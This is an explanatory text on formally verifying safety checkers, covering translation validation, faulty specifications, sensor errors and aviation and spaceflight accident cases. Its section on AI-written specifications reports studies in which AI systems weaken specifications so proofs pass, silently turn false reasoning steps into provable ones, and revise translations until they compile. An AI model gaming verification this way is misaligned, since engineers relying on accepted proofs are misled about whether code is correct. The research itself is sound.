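A verified compiler such as CompCert comes with a proof that any source program without undefined behaviour compiles to a program that behaves as the source allows. Most of the compiler therefore no longer has to be trusted. But the compiler also preserves the source program's mistakes, which, as Dantas and colleagues point out, may include arithmetic whose results are too large for the processor.

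Verifying a whole compiler takes years. A method called translation validation takes less work: it uses an ordinary compiler and proves that each output matches its source. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind, CopilotVerifier. It works with Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write checkers for experimental aircraft and other vehicles. Copilot translates each checker into C code that calls a handler function, supplied by the engineers, when the checker's condition becomes true.

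One of their examples is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18°C and off when it rises above 21°C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless sequence. The C program keeps only five of them in a small array and overwrites the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier shows that the two versions agree in three stages:

1. At the start, the five values in the array equal the first five values of the sequence.
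2. If the array and the sequence agree before a step, they also agree after it, whatever the new temperature is.
3. At every step, both versions call the same handlers with the same values.

This argument uses induction, like the proof of the braking checker's loop invariant, so the result, called a bisimulation, covers any number of steps. For the thermostat, the tool breaks the argument into 49 small statements, and automatic solvers prove all of them. Of these, 30 concern whether the program stays within the bounds of its array.

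The project took just under a year. While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot's translation to C, including unsafe use of memory. For an input of 0, a function that gives the sign of a number returned 0 in Copilot but 1 in the generated C. A checker proved correct in Copilot could therefore have behaved differently in flight.

CopilotVerifier also detects possible overflows. In its strict mode, it rejects a checker that adds 1 to a 32-bit input, because the input might already be the largest possible value. If the engineer declares that this never happens, the tool accepts the checker on that assumption. A less strict mode checks only that the two versions fail on the same inputs, so it can accept a checker that overflows.

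The trusted base is smaller than before but still large. The tool analyses LLVM bitcode, an intermediate language, rather than the final machine code. It uses Clang, an ordinary C compiler, to translate the C program into bitcode, and the proof relies on that translation and on the tool's models of bitcode and Copilot being correct. The tool runs Clang with optimisation turned off, because optimised code is harder to match with the source. Engineers who install an optimised version therefore have to trust that the optimisation was correct, and those who use another compiler have to make sure it doesn't change the program's meaning. Compiling for a processor with 16-bit integers, for example, could change it.

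Floating-point arithmetic is another weak point. By default, CopilotVerifier proves only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order, without modeling what operations such as division and square root do. This was enough to verify a checker that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft, but the proof would not reveal a formula that loses accuracy through rounding, because both versions would lose it equally.

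NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with checkers verified in this way. The checkers warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The case for flying them combined the proof with randomised tests for crashes and measurements showing that the checkers used limited time and memory. The proof also assumes that the handler functions never write to the checker's memory, and the engineers who write those functions have to ensure this themselves.

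## When the specification is wrong

If the compiled program matches the proved one exactly, the proof guarantees that it does what the specification requires, even where the specification is wrong. A faulty specification rarely makes a proof fail, and some faults make the proof easier, so engineers have to look for these faults separately.

### Four kinds of fault

The requirement itself may be wrong. Suppose a company wants a door that opens only for people with a valid badge. The lock also receives a signal from the fire alarm:

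```lean
def unlock (badge fire : Bool) : Bool := badge

theorem unlock_correct (badge fire : Bool) :
    unlock badge fire = badge := rfl
```

The program does what the company asked for, and the door stays locked during a fire. Comparing the program, the specification and the written requirement cannot reveal the problem, because all three agree.

A correct requirement may also be formalised wrongly. Suppose a factory needs one emergency button that stops every machine. The first line below says this, and the second swaps its two quantifiers:

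```text
∃ button, ∀ machine, stops button machine
∀ machine, ∃ button, stops button machine
```

The second line requires only that each machine has some button that stops it, so a factory with fifty machines and a separate button for each would pass. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example, the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum. Swapping the quantifiers gives the statement that for each point there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is true of any function, since the same point can be chosen both times. Lean accepts the swapped statement and its proof.

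Sometimes a specification calls for measuring the wrong thing. *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that used its water supply for firefighting. The designers wanted an alarm for loss of the supply but specified one for low pressure. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the trapped water stayed under pressure and the alarm did not sound.

A specification can also be too weak, like the theorem about the toy permission checker. A braking checker that always brakes never allows acceleration without enough room:

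```lean
def check (A b e v d : ℚ) : Verdict := .brake

theorem never_allows_danger (A b e v d : ℚ)
    (h : 2*b*d < v^2 + (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*v)) :
    check A b e v d ≠ .allow := by simp [check]
```

Compression has a similar trap. A program that copies its input satisfies the rule that decompressing the compressed data returns the original:

```lean
def compress   (x : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := x
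def decompress (x : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := x

theorem round_trip (x : List UInt8) :
    decompress (compress x) = x := rfl
```

The theorem about lean-zip has this form, so it doesn't show that the library makes anything smaller.

Finally, a theorem's assumptions may contradict one another. Suppose one engineer assumes that vehicles enter a section of track at 30 m/s or more, and another adds the section's speed limit of 25 m/s:

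```lean
theorem stops_in_time (v d : ℚ)
    (h₁ : v ≥ 30) (h₂ : v ≤ 25) : d ≥ 0 := by linarith
```

No speed satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem is true but applies to no vehicle. The same one-word proof would establish d < 0, which means that every vehicle overruns. In a real project, the two assumptions might be hundreds of lines apart.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 flying from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, killing two of the 70 people on board. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a second-by-second account of the landing based on the flight recorders.

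An A320 has three ways of slowing down on the runway. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, which puts more weight on the wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine exhaust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. Reverse thrust is very dangerous in flight, so a checker kept the spoilers and reversers locked until its sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. When the pilots had selected them, these were the conditions:

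```text
spoilers:   (left strut compressed ∧ right strut compressed)
            ∨ (left wheels > 72 kt ∧ right wheels > 72 kt)

reversers:  left strut compressed ∧ right strut compressed
```

The struts are the shock absorbers of the two main landing gears, and each counted as compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kg. A speed of 72 knots (kt) is about 133 km/h. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which required the wheels on both sides to turn faster than 80% of a calculated reference speed. Pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

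A storm front was crossing the airport as the flight approached, and earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed in windshear. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but the wind had shifted, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, over its limit of 10. The pilot had banked to the right to counter the expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

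| Time | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches down | 770 m | 170 kt |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear touches down | 1,028 m | 164 kt |
| 15:33:52 | Pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 164 kt |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear registers touchdown | 1,525 m | 154 kt |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 kt |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 kt |
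| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 kt |

The aircraft travelled 755 m, more than a quarter of the runway, in the nine seconds before the left gear registered as on the ground. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft hit an earth bank 90 m beyond the runway and caught fire. The impact killed the captain in the right-hand seat, who was checking the other pilot's flying, and smoke killed a passenger.

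### Why the conditions were false

The aircraft was moving too fast for its full weight to rest on its wheels. It weighed almost 59 tonnes, and Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes at 152 knots. That left about 7 tonnes on the landing gear, but compressing both struts took at least 12.6 tonnes. Leyman calculates that even if the aircraft had landed level, the struts would not have compressed for about four seconds. The bank to the right made the delay longer.

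Wheel speed could also release the spoilers, but the runway had several millimetres of water on it. At high speed and with little weight on them, worn tyres can ride on a film of water instead of gripping the surface. This aquaplaning keeps the wheels from spinning up, so the wet runway removed the second way of releasing the spoilers and delayed the wheel brakes. It did not affect the reversers' condition, which depended only on the struts.

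Leyman's description of the logic differs slightly from the official report's. According to Leyman, one main gear on the ground with its wheels turning at 72 knots was enough to release both spoilers and reversers, so there would have been no delay without aquaplaning. According to the official report, the left wheels also had to be turning fast, and they were off the runway for part of the nine seconds. How much of the delay was due to aquaplaning depends on which description is right.

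### The accident in terms of W, S and R

- R, the requirement: the spoilers and reversers work when the aircraft is moving on the runway and stay locked in flight.
- S, the specification: release them when the conditions on the struts and wheels are true.
- W, the environment assumption: those conditions are true exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Textbook versions often simplify W. Easterbrook's version is that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In either version, half of W held at Warsaw, since the sensor readings never indicated a landing while the aircraft was airborne. The other half failed for nine seconds, when the aircraft was on the runway but the conditions were false. The requirement was correct, but the specification formalised it wrongly by representing "on the runway" with sensor readings that sometimes meant something else.

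The checker gave a false alarm by blocking an action that was safe and urgently needed. A false alarm in a reactor trip system usually costs money, but blocking the thrust reversers on a landing aircraft can be fatal. Releasing them too early can also be fatal, so the designers had no safe default when the evidence was unclear.

Nobody had verified this software in a proof assistant. But a proof that the code met its specification would not have caught the fault, because the software did what its designers had specified. A proof that S and W together imply R would also have succeeded, but it would have relied on a false W.

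Writing down W would at least have given engineers something to measure. Leyman calculates that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather.

The braking logic was one of several causes. The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, such as continuing the landing despite the tailwind, and named the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. It recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) asked of each event in the report whether the accident would have happened without it. By this test, the braking logic counted as a cause, and so did the earth bank and the runway surface, which the commission had left out of its list of causes.

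Leyman's estimates support both sides. The aircraft would have needed about 3,160 m to stop. Without the delay to the spoilers and brakes, it would have needed 2,745 m, just within the 2,800 m runway. But if the crew had kept to the airspeed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, a level landing would have compressed the struts straight away, and the aircraft would have stopped within 2,225 m.

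### How often specifications are to blame

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems in *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage of incidents for each primary cause, from which the counts below are calculated.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
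| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

If this pattern held for checkers, perfect proofs that code meets its specification would prevent only part of the 15% due to design and implementation, and none of the largest group.

The figures don't support much more than that. HSE chose the incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so they are not a random sample of failures. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share between about 29% and 61%. The analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995. It also assigns one primary cause to each incident, although accidents like Warsaw have many, and it covers control systems in general, most of which had not been formally verified.

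### Testing a specification

A vacuity check looks for a specification that holds for empty reasons. To check the assumptions of a theorem, an engineer can try to derive a contradiction from them:

```lean
example (v : ℚ) (h₁ : v ≥ 30) (h₂ : v ≤ 25) : False := by linarith
```

If the prover can derive a contradiction from the theorem's assumptions, the theorem is useless. If it can't, the assumptions may still contradict one another in a way it missed. A more reliable test is to find one situation that satisfies all of them. For the stopping theorem, one such situation is a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with 42.9 m left and brakes that deliver 5 m/s².

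*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates such checks for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. A Verus contract has a precondition, which a function's inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which its output must satisfy. The checks try to prove that no input meets the precondition, or that every possible output meets the postcondition.

A contract can pass both checks and still be too weak. In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The contract requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract permits [9] as well as [3].

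An engineer can expose weaknesses like this by writing down facts that a good specification should imply, then trying to derive them from the specification alone. One such fact is that the shortest list belongs to the collection. Another, for the braking checker, is that a stationary vehicle with 100 m of clear track may move off, which does not follow from `never_allows_danger`. The same method would expose the fault in the door lock, but only if the engineer thought to include a fact about fires.

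In mutation testing, engineers change the program and see whether the proof fails. If they set e to zero in the braking checker's code, which removes the allowance for delay, the proof of the stopping theorem should fail. If they replace the whole policy with "always brake", the proof still succeeds, which shows that the theorem doesn't limit false alarms. Some changes that don't break the proof are harmless, such as adding the same numbers in a different order, so someone has to examine each one. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) cites MutDafny, which uses mutation to assess specifications in Dafny, another language for verified programs.

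Engineers can also test an executable specification on cases where they know the right answer. The specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so a single test with the output [9] would expose the weak contract for the shortest list. *SpecRL* (2026) measures the strength of Dafny specifications by the wrong outputs they reject, and uses this measure as a reward when training a model to write specifications.

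Recorded events make good test cases for a checker in a plant. When the conditions for the spoilers and reversers are tested on the recording from Warsaw, they stay false for nine seconds while the aircraft rolls down the runway. Before the accident, however, engineers would have had to imagine such a landing to test for it.

Obstacle analysis is a systematic way to do this. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* explains it with a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up. The design assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. An analyst looks for anything that could make this assumption false. Switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake could release when the driver doesn't intend to move. The designers then have to exclude that case or use a different signal, such as a button.

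For the A320, the negated assumption describes an aircraft on the runway with one strut uncompressed and one set of wheels turning slowly. An analyst who knew about tyres and crosswind landings might well have thought of a fast landing on standing water with one wing low. The method gives the analyst a precise question, but answering it takes knowledge that has to come from elsewhere.

Independent review brings in people who don't share the writer's assumptions. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin redrew the braking description in the A320's flight manual as diagrams of states and the actions that change them. Some phrases in the manual could refer either to a lever's position or to the act of moving it, and several terms meant the same thing. Ladkin also recommended separate names for a physical condition and its sensed version. The manual was written for pilots,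 so its ambiguities don't show that Airbus's engineers worked from an unclear specification.

Even specifications used as a standard need review. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared AI-written contracts with a benchmark's 762 reference contracts. They screened the references, inspected 61, and judged 36 of those probably defective. After they added a missing guarantee to one of the 36, 10 of the 11 files that had failed the comparison with it had contracts equivalent to the corrected reference.

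### Specifications written by AI

AI systems can now write a program, its specification and its proof together. An accepted proof is therefore weaker evidence than before that the program behaves as intended, because a system can make the proof easier by weakening the specification.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested five language models in four workflows on the 762 tasks, which produced 13,716 files. Of the files that Verus accepted, 42.3% completed the vacuity checks, the tests on known inputs and outputs, and the comparison with the reference contract without being flagged. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Of those that passed the tests, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

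The remaining contracts were not all wrong. A failed proof of equivalence may only mean the proof was too hard for the solver, or that the two contracts differ on inputs that neither allows. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes a similar point about CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark that also requires equivalence proofs and on which even the best models have very low success rates. The 23.6% is firmer evidence because each rejection comes from a concrete case, although the researchers used the reference program and contract to decide which outputs were correct.

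The AI systems whose proofs were accepted more often did not consistently write better contracts. A buyer who chose the system with the most accepted proofs could therefore get the one that writes the loosest specifications.

The program can also mislead the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, 2026) collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three models each program's code and its requirement in English, without saying whether the code was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program.

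Sometimes faulty code still passed verification. Wang, Chen and colleagues call a specification weak if it permits both the right and the wrong behaviour, and misled if it follows the program's mistake. Suppose the braking checker's code omits the allowance for delay and tests only v² ≤ 2bd. A misled specification would require exactly that test, and the proof would succeed. The researchers' workflow did not fully solve this problem. It had the model work out the expected behaviour from the English requirement before looking at the code, and it could stop with a failed verification if a second model judged the specification faithful.

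AI systems can also hide a person's mistake when they translate it into logic. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested eight translation systems on 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and on altered versions of those steps. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so it cannot be proved. All four systems trained specifically for translation often turned false steps into provable statements, which the paper calls silent correction. General-purpose models did so much less often.

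One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 45. A system called Kimina translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false step became provable.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the faithful translation, so the system revised it until it compiled, which removed the error. If an engineer writes down a wrong trip limit, the translation has to preserve the mistake so that a later proof or test can expose it.

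In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect more results of this kind for the company Runtime Verification. In one study, an AI agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5%. In another, leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing software that scored nearly 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, a model essentially reproduced the specification in a well-known paper on the underlying method. AI judges don't reliably catch such failures, and missed a quarter of them in one study of Verus specifications.

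Most of these studies used contest problems, short functions or mathematics, and none tested specifications for a reactor or a train. Newer models may also do better. But an engineer can't tell from an accepted proof whether its specification is correct.

### Whether a proof can show that a specification matches intent

Tolmach and Klaus argue that no proof checker can determine whether a specification matches what people want. Making that judgment is the informal step De Millo and colleagues pointed out, and no proof removes it. If someone writes the intention down as a formula, a proof can show that the specification implies that formula, but someone must still judge whether the formula expresses the intention correctly.

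But that formula may be much easier to judge. Few people could tell at a glance whether the braking checker tests the right inequality, but the stopping theorem connects the inequality to the plain statement that the vehicle never passes the stop point. A reviewer who trusts the proof can concentrate on that statement and the list of assumptions. Two people can also write specifications independently and prove them equivalent, so that a mistake survives only if both made it.

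Supporters of verification can argue that people review a short specification better than code, which is plausible for a checker. A reactor expert could check Darlington's three-row table for the pressure trip without reading any code. But Darlington's full requirements ran to hundreds of pages, so the specification used in a proof is not always short. None of the studies of AI-written specifications measured whether reviewers find more faults in a specification than in the code.

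Reviewers can also miss faults in short specifications. The conditions for the A320's spoilers and reversers fit on three lines, and a reviewer could understand them in a minute. But to find the fault, the reviewer would have needed to know how much lift the wings produce at 150 knots and how standing water affects a worn tyre.

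## When the sensors report a false state

At Warsaw, the A320's sensors measured the struts and wheels accurately, but the designers had misjudged what those measurements meant. Measurements can also be wrong. A theorem about a checker covers every input the program can receive, including false ones, but the requirement concerns the plant's actual state. In Darlington's four-variable model, the relation IN connected that state to the program's inputs, and the engineers had to assume that IN described the sensors correctly.

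### Ways a reading can be wrong

Engineers distinguish a few common sensor faults. The examples here use the braking checker with the earlier values of A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and e = 0.1 s.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The speed reading is always too low by a fixed amount or percentage | It allows acceleration too close to the stop point |
| Stuck value | The reading stays at 5 m/s while the vehicle speeds up to 20 m/s | It requires 3.2 m instead of 42.8 m |
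| Spike | A single reading of 0 at 20 m/s | It may allow one extra cycle of acceleration, which costs 2.8 m |
| Saturation | The sensor cannot read above 30 m/s and the vehicle is travelling at 40 m/s | It requires 94.2 m instead of 165.6 m |
| Delay | The readings of 20 m/s and the distance are half a second old | It requires 42.8 m instead of 57.3 m |
| Spoofing | An attacker makes the sensor give a false reading | It can make any of these mistakes, when the attacker chooses |

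A delay has the same effect as a longer control cycle. If readings are half a second old, an engineer can correct the checker by setting e to 0.6 s instead of 0.1 s, which gives the 57.3 m in the table.

These examples all involve missed alarms. A speed reading that is too high causes false alarms instead, because the checker brakes earlier than necessary.

### A speed reading that is too low

Suppose the true speed is 10% higher than the reading. The vehicle is travelling at 22 m/s, and the sensor reads 20 m/s. The checker uses the reading, so it still allows acceleration with 42.8 m left. With the true speed, the right-hand side of its inequality is

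22² + 7 × (0.02 + 0.2 × 22) = 514.94

so the vehicle needs 51.5 m.

A vehicle moving at 22 m/s needs 48.4 m to brake, so with 42.9 m left it can no longer stop in time. But the checker still allows it to accelerate. If it accelerates for one more cycle and then brakes, it passes the stop point at about 9 m/s and comes to rest 8.6 m beyond it.

Both theorems about the checker are still true. The code theorem requires "allow" for an input of 20 m/s and 42.9 m, and the program returned "allow". The stopping theorem assumes that the reading equals the true speed, so it doesn't apply to this vehicle.

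### Adding a margin for error

An engineer can repair the argument by replacing the assumption of an exact reading with a weaker one. Let r be the reading, and assume the true speed v is never more than 1.1r. The checker then uses u = 1.1r, the highest speed consistent with the reading, in its inequality.

The following theorem shows that this is enough. If the checker allows acceleration at speed u, and the true speed is no higher than u, then it would also have allowed acceleration at the true speed:

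```lean
theorem allow_despite_error (A b e v u d : ℚ)
    (hA : 0 ≤ A) (hb : 0 < b) (he : 0 ≤ e) (hv : 0 ≤ v)
    (bound : v ≤ u) (h : check A b e u d = .allow) :
    check A b e v d = .allow := by
  rw [check_correct] at h ⊢
  have h₁ : v^2 ≤ u^2 := by gcongr
  have h₂ : (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*v)
      ≤ (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*u) := by gcongr
  linarith
```

The proof works because the right-hand side of the inequality grows with speed. The inequality therefore holds for the true speed, and the stopping theorem applies as before. Errors in distance need a similar correction. If the reading may be up to 5 m too long, the checker subtracts 5 m from it.

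Even when the sensor is accurate, the margin makes the checker intervene earlier on every approach. At a true speed of 20 m/s, the checker requires 51.5 m instead of 42.8 m, a difference of 8.7 m. At 40 m/s, the difference is 34.2 m. A fixed bound would restrict even a parked vehicle. If the true speed could be up to 2 m/s above the reading, the checker would have to treat a parked vehicle as moving at 2 m/s, and it would prevent the vehicle from moving off within 0.7 m of the stop point.

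The bound is itself an assumption about the world. If the true speed is 12% above the reading instead of 10%, the vehicle can still overrun by 1.8 m. Engineers can test the bound by comparing the sensor with a more accurate instrument, but they have to do so in the right conditions. A sensor that counts wheel turns may be accurate to 1% on a dry track. But when a wheel slides during braking, it turns too slowly for the vehicle's speed, and if it locks, the reading drops to zero, an error that no percentage margin can cover.

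Xiang and colleagues measure how much safety a bounded error removes. In one example, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h must start braking at least 40 m from an obstacle and normally starts at 60 m. An attacker who can shift the distance reading by 10 m can make the vehicle start braking at 50 m. It still stops in time, but it loses half of its 20 m margin. They express robustness as the ratio of the safety left under attack to the original safety, so a ratio of 1 means the attack does no harm. Designers can use this ratio to compare two systems that are both safe when the sensors work.

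The method assumes that the attacker can only shift the reading by a known amount. If the attacker could set the reading to any value, regardless of the plant's actual state, the reading would give the checker no information. A checker with no other sensor could then guarantee safety only by always braking.

### Qantas flight 72

In the next three cases, a program acted on false readings and did what its designers had specified. Nobody had proved any of these programs correct in a proof assistant, but, as at Warsaw, a proof of the code would not have prevented the accidents.

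On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The Airbus A330's flight computers were responding to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down to reduce it. Three separate units supplied the angle, and one began sending brief false values that it marked as valid, including 50.6° when the true angle was about 2°.

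With three readings, designers often use the median, which ignores a single extreme value. Airbus did not use the median for the angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could give similar wrong readings and outvote the correct one. This had happened with an earlier algorithm on a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, so Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

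ATSB's full report describes the new version, which normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how quickly the result could change. It handled false readings as follows:

1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
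3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took a new average of the current readings. For this one sample, they did not compare the sensors with one another or limit the size of the change.

Designers needed a fresh value at that point because 1.2 seconds was the longest an aircraft could safely rely on an old one while manoeuvring. The method dealt correctly with a single spike, a permanent jump and a steady drift. It failed if a second spike was present exactly when the holding period ended. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with this sequence:

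| Time since first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Response of the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.6° | Hold the earlier value of 2.3° |
| Less than 1 s | Normal | Keep using unit 1, since the spike was too short to reject it |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | Accept the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Normal | Bring the value down gradually |

The limit on sudden changes made the last step worse by slowing the return to the correct value. Two protective functions responded to the false angle, one moving the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 4° and the other by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks could not affect the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, after a more complicated series of at least four spikes.

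The computers had followed their design. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few, if any, on any one flight. It had considered spikes and other failures of a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle any of them. Reviews, simulations, laboratory tests and flight tests did not expose this mistake. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, but could not determine what triggered this.

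A proof might also have missed the problem, because a theorem that assumed only isolated spikes would have been true of this algorithm. But Airbus's broader conclusion, that no failure of a single unit could cause a pitch-down, was false. An attempt to prove it would have failed if engineers had allowed the faulty unit to send any sequence of values. A model checker could have found the two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, much as VTT's searches found unlikely combinations of readings in Finland. ATSB (2011) reports that Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit would not affect it.

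The failure was the only known pitch-down of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for an accident of that severity.

### Schiaparelli

The European test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016*, the inquiry report by the European Space Agency's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the crash to a motion sensor that reached the top of its range.

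When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor reported its maximum rate and raised a flag to show that it was saturated. The software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up its rotation over time. While the flag was raised, the software added rotation at the maximum rate in one direction, although the lander was swinging back and forth.

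The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. According to an agency statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), the saturation lasted about one second. By then the estimated direction was wrong by about 165°, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of about 2.5°.

The radar altimeter was working correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km became an altitude of −3.9 km.

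The software checked whether the radar and the motion sensor agreed. They disagreed for more than five seconds, but the software used the radar anyway because the lander could not land without it. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error, and had not planned for a correct radar reading combined with a wrong estimate of tilt.

Because the calculated altitude was negative, Schiaparelli released its parachute and fired its thrusters too early. The rule for turning the thrusters off used a measure of energy that combined height and speed. The negative altitude put this measure far below the limit, so the thrusters stopped after three seconds, while the lander was still about 3.7 km above the surface. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the impact speed as 540 km/h.

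Specialists who examined the flight software concluded that it had performed as expected. It even included a sign error that came from an incomplete requirement, though tests after the crash showed that the error made no difference. The false assumptions were that the lander would not swing fast enough to saturate the sensor and that any saturation would be brief.

Simulations had not exposed either assumption because their models included both. The main contractor had written the model of the motion sensor, and nobody had measured how long the real unit kept its saturation flag set. The parachute model left out changes in the parachute's open area, which can make a lander swing violently at supersonic speed. After the crash, NASA ran more detailed simulations, and the sensor saturated in many of them.

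Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple checks, such as whether the altitude is negative or the lander appears to have dropped from 3.7 km to below the ground in one second. The inquiry board believed a landing might still have been possible after the error, because the radar could have helped correct the estimate of tilt. But the software would have needed a backup method of landing, since detecting an impossible altitude doesn't by itself provide a correct one.

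### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in manual flight when the angle of attack became too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Before Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, technicians replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a repaired one that had a bias of 21°. During the flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false reading. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after also receiving false angle-of-attack readings. Malaysiakini reports that all 157 people on board died.

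MCAS behaved as specified for the angle it received. When the pilots used the electric trim switches to raise the nose, they also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A correct reading would have fallen as the nose came down, but the biased reading stayed high, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it within about three seconds. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", one level below "hazardous", so it did not have to do the more detailed analysis that could have identified the single sensor as a weakness. Its simulator tests had not included repeated activations or moved the stabiliser as far as a single activation could.

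The pilots had more to deal with than those tests suggested, and the manuals did not describe MCAS. The false reading also triggered a continuous stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard, but a software error had tied it to an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought.

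The sensor error alone did not make a crash inevitable. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew eventually switched off the electric stabiliser motor and landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

Boeing announced that MCAS would in future compare both sensors, according to World of Aviation. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. This can be enough for a function such as MCAS, which can stay off when the readings disagree, but it would not be enough for one the aircraft needed at every moment.

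### What voting can and cannot do

If one of three sensors gives a false reading and the other two are accurate, the median is never outside the range of the two accurate readings. The median can be the false reading, but only when that reading lies between the accurate ones. This holds for any false value, so engineers don't need to list the ways a sensor might fail.

Two-out-of-four voting extends this protection to more failures, but a common cause can defeat both methods. On the A340 test flight, for example, the same airflow affected sensors 2 and 3. Ice could also affect several sensors at once, and so could calibrating them all with one faulty instrument.

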